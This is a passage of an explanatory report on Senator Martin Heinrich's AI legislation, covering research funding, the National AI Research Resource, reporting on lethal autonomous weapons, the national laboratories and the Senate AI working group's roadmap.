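# Senator Martin Heinrich on artificial intelligence, national security and Senate legislation

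## Who is Martin Heinrich, and what has he done to fund AI research?

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, is the senior U.S. senator from New Mexico. Artificial intelligence has been one of his main legislative subjects since 2019, when he co-founded the Senate AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of senators who study the technology and promote bills about it. His first AI bill dealt with research funding, and he has returned to the subject in every Congress since. Parts of his proposals are now law, mostly in wording from the House of Representatives. His main research bill, which would give university researchers access to large-scale computing, is still pending.

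Heinrich earned a degree in mechanical engineering from the University of Missouri in 1995. He served on Albuquerque's city council from 2004 to 2008 and in the House from 2009 to 2013. He entered the Senate in January 2013 and won re-election in 2018 and 2024. He has served on four Senate committees that matter for AI: Armed Services, Intelligence, Appropriations, and Energy and Natural Resources. He has been the ranking member of the energy committee, meaning the senior member from the minority party, since January 2025.

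Judging Heinrich's record requires distinguishing authorizations from appropriations. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may name a sum for it, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money. Congress can authorize a billion dollars for a programme and then appropriate nothing, so an authorized sum is closer to a ceiling than a budget. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on defence policy, nearly always passes. *FY21 NDAA Enacted* (Thomas, 2021) counted the fiscal 2021 edition as the sixtieth in a row. *Many Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Included in the NDAA* (RTInsights, 2021) explained that legislators commonly attach unrelated provisions to a bill that has to pass by a deadline. Heinrich has advanced much of his AI legislation this way.

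Many of his proposals also come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. Heinrich's office credits it with ideas on research computing, military training and pandemic preparedness. The $32 billion yearly spending target in the Senate working group's 2024 roadmap also came from the commission.

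### The Senate AI Caucus

Heinrich and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, announced the Senate AI Caucus on 13 March 2019. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed four other initial members: the Democrats Brian Schatz and Gary Peters and the Republicans Cory Gardner and Joni Ernst. One of the caucus's main goals was to connect members and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. Heinrich spoke of striking a balance that would let universities, industry, agencies and the national laboratories use AI for the public's benefit. Portman called the technology "a mix of promise and pitfall". Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, has since replaced Portman as co-chair.

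A caucus can brief senators, find co-sponsors from the other party and agree on a text that a committee might later take up. It has no formal power, so unlike a committee, it cannot hold a bill, amend it or send it to the Senate floor.

This makes the caucus's legislative record hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, a page on Senator Martin Heinrich's Senate website, counts 15 bills that have become law since 2019 and names five of them. All five were passed as part of two very large laws from the winter of 2020–21, the NDAA for fiscal 2021 and that year's omnibus spending act. "Became law" therefore means that Congress put a version of the bill's contents into a bigger bill. That is a normal way to legislate, and often the only realistic one for small technical measures. But it leaves unclear how much of the final text came from the caucus, and the best-documented case suggests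 that it can be less than the count implies.

### The AI Initiative Act, from bill to law

Heinrich introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, S. 1558, with Portman and Schatz on 21 May 2019. Defense Daily described it as the first legislation from the caucus. The bill, reproduced in full in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 1558* (2019), ordered the president to set up a national AI research initiative and created three bodies to run it: a coordination office under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a committee of federal agencies and a committee of outside advisers.

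The money would have gone to three agencies over five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, would have received $40 million a year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research in computing, would have supported up to five research and education centres at $20 million a year each. The Department of Energy would have received $300 million a year for its research programme and up to five more centres. These amounts add up to the $2.2 billion Heinrich advertised if NSF opened all five of its centres.

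The Senate sent S. 1558 to its Commerce Committee, on which Heinrich did not sit. Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill* records that he then filed the bill's whole text as an amendment to the defence bill, the NDAA for fiscal 2020. His argument there was largely about China. He said ethical, safety and privacy principles would be at risk if the United States left AI development to other countries, and he pointed to China's use of AI surveillance against the Uighurs. The amendment was not included in that year's law. S. 1558 never left committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2019) lists it as dead.

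The legislation that became law started in the House. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, H.R. 6216. McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, called it Congress's most ambitious attempt so far to advance AI, at nearly $6.5 billion over five years. As a separate bill it also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6216* (2020), but the House included the bill's contents in its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. The Senate's version had no equivalent, as the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) noted, and it was unclear for months whether the provisions would survive negotiations between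 the two chambers.

The AI provisions survived, but President Trump then vetoed the whole defence bill. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230, the legal protection for online platforms, and that it provided for renaming military bases. According to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021), the House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021.

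Heinrich's office has described the enacted law as a modified version of his bill, which is a fair description of its design. The law's text, available in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), has the same parts as S. 1558: a presidential initiative, a White House office, an interagency committee, outside advisers, and research programmes at NIST, NSF and the Energy Department. Inside Global Tech also named S. 1558 and H.R. 6216 as the earlier bills that the provisions built on.

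That is a generous description of the text. The law carries the House bill's title, its definition of AI and its division into chapters. The shared design was not Heinrich's alone either. *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), a bill summary from the American Institute of Physics, describes a House counterpart from that year with the same office, advisory committee and research centres. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the House's GrAITR Act as related to S. 1558. That bill dates from 10 April 2019, almost six weeks before Heinrich introduced his.

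Several of Heinrich's more specific provisions are missing from the law:

- S. 1558 allowed the AI industry no more than half the seats on the advisory committee. The law sets no such limit.
- S. 1558 reserved one NSF centre for school education and one for a minority-serving institution. The law has no reserved places, though it does fund AI education in schools separately.
- S. 1558 promised at least one Energy Department centre to a nuclear weapons laboratory. Two of the country's three are based in New Mexico. The law makes no such promise.
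- S. 1558 required a yearly Labor Department report on jobs created in AI. The law has only a single National Academies study of AI and the workforce.

The House added a requirement, absent from S. 1558, that NIST write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, a summary by House Science Committee Democrats, lists this requirement among the bill's main provisions. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and it is probably the law's best-known product.

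The House also made concessions. Its bill would have required every applicant for NSF research funding to include an ethics statement, but the law requires only a report on options for doing so. The negotiators also removed the development of voluntary standards from the initiative's list of activities, although NIST kept a role in such standards under another part of the law.

### What Congress authorized, and what it spent

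The sums changed more than the structure did. The figures below add up the yearly amounts in each text.

| Agency | S. 1558, fiscal 2020–24 | Enacted law, fiscal 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | up to $500 million | $4.80 billion |
| Department of Energy | $1.5 billion | $1.15 billion |
| NIST | $200 million | $391 million |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | none | $10 million, 2021 only |
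| Total | up to $2.2 billion | $6.35 billion |

The law authorized almost three times what Heinrich had proposed, and nearly all of the increase was for NSF. His bill would have authorized more than the law did for only one agency, the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories.

These amounts are authorizations, and a good part of the NSF figure covered work already under way. HealthExec's *Mega dollars, major support forthcoming for AI R&D*, relaying a report by Jeffrey Mervis in *Science*, put NSF's 2020 AI spending at an estimated $510 million, compared with the $868 million the law authorized for 2021. NSF had also started its network of AI research institutes before the law passed. It had seven at the time, each with roughly $20 million over five years. S. 1558 would have given each of the centres it proposed that much every year.

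It is difficult to establish how much of the authorized money Congress then provided, because it funds NSF through a few broad accounts and lets the agency divide most of the money among fields. The 2020 law requires a yearly spending report, which is published by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Federal Budget IQ used these reports in its *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* to calculate that unclassified funding for AI and information technology together rose by $2.8 billion between fiscal 2021 and 2025, or about 6 per cent a year. This total cannot show whether Congress provided the full authorized amount, because it combines AI with other computing research and the 2025 figure is a budget request.

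### The National AI Research Resource

Section 5106 of the same law created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The law defines this as a system that gives researchers and students computing power, data sets ready for AI work, teaching materials and technical help. The bill that Johnson and Lucas introduced had instead asked Congress's audit office for a report on the country's computing needs. A 2020 Senate bill, S. 3890, had proposed a similar task force to plan a national research cloud, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020*. The caucus therefore has a stronger claim to a share in this section than in the initiative as a whole.

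Heinrich's office says that the NSCAI's final report recommended the NAIRR and that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI did much to develop the concept. The report came out in March 2021, though, two months after Congress had created the task force, so it may have strengthened the case for the resource but did not start it.

The task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. Its job was to judge whether the resource was feasible and advisable, and to say who should own it, how to govern, secure and pay for it, and what it meant for privacy and civil rights. It delivered its final report in January 2023 and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of this was for computing, data and other resources, and most of the rest was for running the system.

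NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organizations, which contributed computing time, models, data and training. The pilot was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The pilot continued, but no law required any agency to maintain it.

Heinrich's CREATE AI Act would permanently establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. He introduced it in July 2023 with Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrat Cory Booker. The Senate Commerce Committee, which had not advanced an earlier bill, S. 1558, approved the act in 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The same four senators reintroduced it on 29 April 2026.

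According to Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, users would get computing power, an open-source software environment and "structured access" to AI models, meaning access through a controlled interface. They would also get curated data sets, training, user support and a catalogue of testbeds for trying out AI systems, including a joint project with NIST. The resource would be open to researchers, teachers and students at universities, non-profit organizations and federally funded agencies. Under the bill's 2023 text, NSF would oversee it through a dedicated office, a committee of federal agencies would set its direction, and an outside organization would run it day to day.

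The bill's sponsors give different reasons for supporting it. Booker argues that the cost of AI work has sidelined too many scientists, and that a shared resource would keep a few large companies from deciding the direction of the field. Young's argument is about competition with China. Rounds presents the bill as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan and to help universities in South Dakota. Heinrich argues for both wider access and safety, and one of the resource's four stated goals is to test and evaluate AI systems in use in the United States. This range of reasons probably helps explain why the bill keeps its support in both parties.

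One reasonable doubt about the NAIRR is whether it duplicates existing programmes. The 2020 law already requires the Energy Department to make high-performance computing at the national laboratories available for AI research, and NSF to ensure adequate access to research infrastructure, including commercial cloud services. The best reply is that these programmes are scattered and serve their own agencies' purposes, while the NAIRR would offer a single point of access, with data and technical support. That reply holds only if the NAIRR's parts work together. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, won an amendment in 2026 to make its resources interoperable, which partly addresses this concern.

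The other doubt is cost. Heinrich's office says that he included $30 million for the NAIRR in the Senate's spending bill for fiscal 2025. The task force's estimate averages more than $430 million a year, so this was about 7 per cent of what the plan required. Congress did not enact the bill in that form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, it instead funded NSF for the whole year at the 2024 level through a stopgap law. Supporters can answer that $2.6 billion over six years is modest for national research infrastructure, and that companies can pay part of it, as they have in the pilot. But the pilot's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and relying on their contributions is hard to reconcile with Booker's hope of making research less dependent on large companies.

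The CREATE AI Act has moved furthest in the House, where Don Beyer, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor the companion version, H.R. 2385. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, with mainly technical changes, and that vote is the latest recorded step. At the same session, the committee approved a bill to write the federal AI standards centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs. If the CREATE AI Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Heinrich and his co-sponsors would have to introduce it for a third time.

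### Newer proposals

In May 2025 Heinrich published a request for information, a public call for comments, on his proposed American Science Acceleration Project. The project aims to build national AI infrastructure that would make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030. The request gave no method for measuring that acceleration, and it did not create a programme or provide funding.

The AI Grand Challenges Act, which Booker, Rounds and Heinrich introduced in 2024, is narrower. It would have NSF run prize competitions for solving hard problems with AI. The 2020 law already directs NSF to hold AI prize competitions "as appropriate", which leaves the agency largely free to interpret that duty. The bill would make it a defined programme.

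## What has he proposed for AI in defence, the national laboratories and intelligence?

Heinrich has used the yearly defence law mainly to help the military recruit and train people who understand AI. Since 2024 he has also pressed the Pentagon to tell Congress which autonomous weapons it approves. None of the defence measures his office lists would ban a weapon or restrict how commanders use it. His work on the Energy and Intelligence committees has focused less on AI itself than on defending the national laboratories' budgets and calling for closer oversight of the intelligence agencies.

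### Recruiting and training

Parts of the 2020 AI for the Armed Forces Act became law in the fiscal 2021 defence act, which also set up the National AI Initiative. Section 594 requires the Pentagon to add a supplementary test of computational thinking, which includes skills such as breaking a problem into steps a computer can carry out, to the aptitude exam for recruits. Section 1751 requires guidance on using direct hiring, which lets managers skip parts of the government's usual competitive process, to recruit AI, data science and software specialists. Neither section provides for buying AI systems or limits them.

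Heinrich and Portman announced two more bills in 2021, after the NSCAI delivered its final report, according to *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a release from Heinrich's office. The Artificial Intelligence for the Military Act would have improved training on AI and other new technologies for junior officers and the Pentagon's leaders. The broader Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act would have created a chief digital recruiting officer in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. It would also have given the Pentagon a $50 million pilot fund for turning promising AI prototypes into tools that troops could use, and required a plan for paying to develop, test and continuously update AI software.

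The same bill contained Heinrich's most ambitious oversight proposal of that period, a NIST-run scheme to accredit organizations that review AI systems. Accredited reviewers would have examined systems used by the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI for their effects on Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The bill also urged the National Science Foundation to make AI safety and ethics a focus of its new research institutes, but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force.

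Congress did not pass either bill in full, but the defence law for fiscal 2022 includes close counterparts to two of their proposals: a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon and courses on emerging technology for senior leaders. The accreditation scheme, which would have brought in outside reviewers, seems to have been less successful, as it is missing from the list of AI achievements that his office published in April 2026.

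Even the provisions that became law have evidently had limited effect on the Pentagon. The fiscal 2020 defence law required it to plan for its digital engineering workforce and appoint an officer to manage recruitment, according to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Five years later, Congress used the fiscal 2025 law to stress that the department should carry out the original requirement urgently and concentrate on AI staff. By then at least four defence laws had dealt with digital recruiting.

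### Pandemic preparedness

The MedShield Act would carry out another NSCAI recommendation by creating a national programme that uses AI to prepare for and respond to pandemics. Heinrich reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and his office has reported no later step. It has the same January 2027 deadline for passage as the CREATE AI Act.

The idea has some precedent. At a Senate Energy Committee hearing in September 2023, transcribed in Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, chairman Joe Manchin said that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had used AI to model coronavirus proteins for vaccine development. He also described a class exercise at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training, and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University cautioned that many biological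 steps separate a genetic sequence from a weapon capable of mass harm. MedShield, as Heinrich's office describes it, would use AI to defend against outbreaks and would not restrict what chatbots can tell their users.

### The figure of $521 million

Heinrich's office says that in May 2024 he "successfully supported" the authorization of more than $521 million for AI and autonomy programmes in the fiscal 2025 defence law. The money cannot have been authorized by then. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act Executive Summary* (2024) records that the committee voted 22 to 3 on 13 June to send its version to the Senate floor, and the two chambers did not release their agreed text until December. The figure may come from a request or an early draft.

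The office does not list the programmes that make up the total, so a reader cannot match it to the law's funding tables. The word "supported" does not mean that Heinrich added the money, since any senator who backs the defence bill supports everything in it. The law also only authorizes the money, which Congress must appropriate separately.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person can watch and override. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile that pursues a target an operator has already chosen.

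Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy updated in 2023, sets out how the department approves these weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Pentagon officials had said little in public about which weapons had been reviewed or what the reviews had decided.

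Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 defence law deals with that silence. Its text, in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the defense secretary to report to the congressional defence committees by the end of 2025 and every year after that until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that:

- senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates;
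- have received a waiver from review, with dates;
- are still under review;
- did not win approval.

Heinrich's office says in a release that this provision mirrors an amendment he proposed in 2024. The release does not quote the amendment, so it is evidence that the two are similar but does not establish that he wrote section 1066.

Section 1066 requires the department to inform Congress about weapons but does not restrict them. If the three officials approve a drone that picks its own targets, the defence committees will learn its name and approval date, perhaps many months later. They can then question officials, ask for test results or cut the drone's funding in the next budget. But the section does not delay the drone's use, set a standard for its accuracy or require a person to approve each strike. If the department waives the review, it only has to put the weapon on a different list.

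The lists also have gaps. The section's title refers to deployment, but none of the four lists has to include where the military has used a weapon or how well it performed. Any weapon that the directive exempts from review would seem to be left off all four. The reports must be unclassified, which should make them easier to release, but they can have a classified annex, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

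Still, the duty to disclose waivers and refusals is useful because a department has little reason to publicise them. The duty also covers any document that replaces the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new policy under another name. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without congressional approval. Section 1066 would require the Pentagon to disclose a waiver, but it might not require disclosure of a new interpretation under which a weapon no longer needed review. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how an updated directive would keep autonomous weapons from harming American troops.

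Congress has since amended the reporting duty through the fiscal 2026 defence law. A draft amendment from June 2026, on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the reports to also assess how the Pentagon ensures "human command responsibility" for targeting and the use of force.

Other legislators have gone further and proposed rules for the weapons themselves. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July 2026 by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs. The bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. In the Senate, the Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026 that includes a framework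 based on human judgment and responsibility. The framework largely follows language from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Supporters of such rules think reporting comes too late, because a report to Congress the following December cannot undo an attack on the wrong target. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined AI and national security figures in a letter asking Congress to keep the final decision on lethal force with humans. The signatories included a former general counsel of the Army and a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon.

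The case for fewer restrictions rests largely on speed. A person may be too slow to approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles, so the House bill exempts missile defence. A broad approval rule could also put American forces at a disadvantage against an opponent without one. The Senate committee tried to satisfy both sides. In its bill, it emphasized human responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

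Heinrich's own proposals combine faster adoption with disclosure. When he announced the 2021 bills, he said strengthening the federal digital workforce openly would show adversaries that the country was ready for AI. He also wanted to increase public trust in the technology. These aims are compatible, and section 1066 serves the second while barely hindering the first. But the section works only if committees read the reports and are willing to act on them. Anyone who thinks some decisions to kill should always require a person's approval will find it inadequate.

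### Los Alamos, Sandia and the Energy Department

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories. Two of them, Los Alamos and Sandia, are in New Mexico, which gives Heinrich a local interest in their AI work. A background note from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (2023) named both among six laboratories with "world leading capability" that had been studying the challenges of AI. *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), the official record of a September 2024 hearing, gives examples of the department's AI work. Los Alamos was one of at least four laboratories with a group working to defend AI systems against cyberattack. Sandia was using AI to monitor pipelines and other infrastructure in remote places. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, was testing how capable AI models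 were on nuclear and radiological questions.

The laboratories' work also makes them targets for spies. At the 2024 hearing, John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, cited a report that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021.

Heinrich was a member of the committee for both this hearing and the one in September 2023, but neither transcript shows him asking questions. Senators could also submit written questions. The main AI bill at the 2024 hearing came from Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. It would have created AI research centres at the laboratories and a programme for assessing security risks.

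One exchange bore directly on Heinrich's CREATE AI Act. Manchin asked whether the National Science Foundation was duplicating the laboratories' work, and Helena Fu, who directed the Energy Department's office for emerging technologies, brought up the NAIRR. She called the agencies' roles complementary, saying that the foundation trains people and funds university research while the department takes on problems that need very large teams and machines. Her department had extended the life of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and opened it to researchers in the NAIRR pilot. Sharing Summit is a practical answer to the worry about duplication, although Fu was not a neutral judge of her own department's programmes.

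As ranking member, Heinrich made his clearest argument about AI at the laboratories during a June 2025 hearing on the Energy Department's budget. He noted that Energy Secretary Chris Wright often called AI the Manhattan Project of our time. Yet the administration's proposed budget would have cut the department's Office of Science by 14 per cent and ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research, by 57 per cent. Heinrich said the department's main AI research took place in these offices. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The President's Budget Request for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026), he also said the laboratories had told him they stood to lose $2.75 billion, or 11 per cent of their 2024 funding, and more than 7,700 jobs.

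Wright replied in his statement that the department would give priority to research that could produce true breakthroughs, and pointed out that it had four of the world's ten most powerful computers. Mike Lee, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the department's budget had "ballooned" and that it should return to basic research. Heinrich's figures show a tension between what the administration said and what it requested. They do not show how much AI research would have suffered, because the Office of Science and the laboratories also do a great deal of other work, and the department could cut the total while protecting AI. The budget was also only a request, which Congress could reject.

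Five months later, in November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order establishing the Genesis Mission, a large AI programme at the laboratories. It is meant to link the 17 laboratories' supercomputers with AI systems and quantum technology. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution* gives its goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. A search found no statement by Heinrich on the mission, but his June 2025 argument would apply to it, since it relies on the laboratories and staff whose funding he was defending.

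### Location data and surveillance

Heinrich's clearest link between AI and intelligence concerns the sale of phone location data. A 2024 executive order required the Justice Department to regulate sales of sensitive data to Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The department banned the sale of federal employees' location data to foreign adversaries and imposed a complete ban for 736 government sites. But its list left out the White House, CIA headquarters and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Heinrich, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Sara Jacobs complained about these omissions in a letter, which Heinrich's office describes in *Heinrich, Wyden, Jacobs*.

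AI makes such gaps more dangerous. According to the executive order, foreign governments could use it to find patterns across unrelated data sets and identify people whose links to government would not show up in any single data set. A company selling location records may not know which phones belong to government employees, so a ban covering a whole site offers more protection than one that depends on knowing whose phone it is. The three legislators asked for a protected zone around the entire Washington region, but that zone would not by itself cover Los Alamos or Sandia.

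Heinrich also signed a 2026 letter asking the Pentagon to protect troops from location tracking. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had confirmed receiving several reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. The letter asked the Pentagon to disable the advertising ID on its phones, a number that lets companies track a device, and to replace browsers designed to collect data. It did not mention AI. Heinrich's office titled its release *In letter to DoD, Heinrich Reveals That Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial*, which gives him more credit than the details support. Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, led the letter, and Central Command had given the information in answer to questions from Wyden's office.

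Heinrich's vote against the 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly policy bill for the intelligence agencies, was likewise about oversight in general. In *Heinrich Statement on Voting Against Intelligence Authorization Act*, he gave no reason connected with AI. He acknowledged that the bill had some accountability provisions but said it weakened the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in effect endorsed the administration's purges of career officials, and ignored the director's politicization of intelligence. He also had "deep concerns" about its classified annex.

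He has also supported changes to surveillance law. The Congressional Record lists him as a co-sponsor of S. 3961, a 2024 bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Mike Lee to reform the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and increase transparency and oversight.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a more recent bill on AI and surveillance, U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), on 27 April 2026 without Heinrich or any other co-sponsor. The bill would require the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to report every AI system with access to "unminimized" information, meaning intercepted material from which agencies have not yet removed or masked details about Americans. They would have to include how they tested each system and how people review its work. They would also have to notify Congress and the surveillance courts before giving any new system access.

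## What did the Senate AI working group produce, and what came of it?

The AI working group held nine closed forums with experts in autumn 2023 and published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its 31 pages of advice to Senate committees are fairly firm on research funding and mostly tentative on regulation. Congress has since passed laws on two of the narrower subjects the roadmap covers, autonomous weapons and intimate deepfakes. It has not come close to meeting the roadmap's largest request, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence.

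### How the group formed

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, he had recruited Heinrich, Rounds and Young by the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress on 16 May to regulate the technology. The four met in Schumer's office the next day and then almost every week, in person or by phone.

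Schumer hoped to repeat his success with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Young had been his main Republican partner on that law. Rounds was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, and Heinrich had an engineering degree and had run the Senate AI Caucus for four years. But legislators had refined their semiconductor proposals for years, while the AI boom, in Young's words, "hit most of us like a big bang". Schumer still predicted in July 2023 that a package of bills would be ready within "months". Heinrich also wanted a package, made up of whatever both parties already supported.

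Heinrich's own part is hard to determine because the four senators planned their work in private, and outsiders cannot tell who proposed what. *READ OUT*, a release from his office, says he had "a lead role" in the group and hosted the first forum. Bloomberg Government described Schumer as the leader, and all four senators ran the forums together.

The roadmap includes several of Heinrich's causes. It calls for passing his CREATE AI Act, cites the AI Grand Challenges Act as a model for prize competitions, and urges the Pentagon to develop the digital careers that the fiscal 2020 defence law required. But these were shared priorities, as Rounds and Young had co-sponsored the CREATE AI Act and Rounds had also helped introduce the prize bill.

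### The AI Insight Forums

The group began with three briefings for senators in summer 2023, including the first classified briefing on AI alone for the whole Senate. The nine forums followed. The guest lists that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published with the roadmap give these subjects and numbers:

- 13 September: opening forum (31 names)
- 24 October: innovation (21)
- 1 November: the workforce (15), and high-impact uses such as lending, housing and health care (16)
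- 8 November: elections and democracy (18), and privacy and liability (16)
- 29 November: transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright (19)
- 6 December: long-term risks (17), and national security (21)

Heinrich's office counted only 22 experts at the opening forum. The difference seems to come from nine organizations that each had a second person on the list.

Nine of those 22 experts were chief executives of technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Later forums were more mixed. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from unions, and the national security forum included a former director of Los Alamos and Rob Portman, Heinrich's former caucus co-chair.

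The public could not attend the forums. The senators, who acted as moderators, wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who rarely met. They later published a one-paragraph summary of each forum and links to guests' written statements. Readers can therefore see much of what the experts submitted, but not how they answered one another or what the senators asked.

Schumer opened the forum on long-term risks by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI will be disastrous for humanity. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* reported that the answers varied widely and some guests declined to give one. A participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". The guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe, and Andrew Ng, who has dismissed such fears. Schumer would not share his own estimate,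 but he said that some people were less worried than he had expected.

The published summary mentions the disagreement but gives no figures, and it records that guests mostly agreed on the need for more research. Figures might not have helped much, because two people who both answer "10 per cent" may be thinking of different disasters and different decades.

After the last forum, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills. He would not name them, because he thought committees would be less willing to take up measures the four senators had already claimed.

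### The $32 billion target

The group's most specific request is for federal spending on non-defence AI to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". Even this request is indirect, because the senators encourage the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to "continue assessing" how to meet AI's funding needs, with that sum as the goal. They also propose emergency appropriations, which Congress can pass outside the normal yearly budget, to make up the shortfall.

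The figure comes from the NSCAI's 2021 report, which recommended doubling the budget each year, from $8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Congress had so far ignored that advice. According to the roadmap, everyone at the innovation forum agreed that the government should spend at least this much. The agreement was broad, since the guests ranged from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to the president of the NAACP. But several of them worked for universities or companies that might benefit from the money, and one ran a policy organization chaired by Eric Schmidt, who had also chaired the NSCAI.

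The senators list many uses for the money, including research across several agencies, unfunded science programmes from the CHIPS and Science Act, the National AI Research Resource, NIST's AI Safety Institute, enforcement of export controls and grants for election security. They do not say how much each should receive. They give no total for defence, although Schumer suggested that a similar amount could go there, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

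In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the senators had taken the NSCAI's total and attached a "laundry list" to it. He also relayed an objection from the Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which called the plan a "pork barrel" and cited a forecast that private American investment in AI would reach $82 billion the following year. The board's objection is a good argument against subsidising commercial products, but a weaker one against funding public research and safety testing, where companies have less reason to invest because others share the benefits.

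### Existing law, privacy, jobs and elections

Richards (2024), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap. The four senators commit to a policy in those that use "supports," but leave the decision to a committee in those that use "consider" or "explore."

The working group supports "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and says it should cover data minimization (companies collecting no more data than they need), security, consent, consumers' rights and data brokers.

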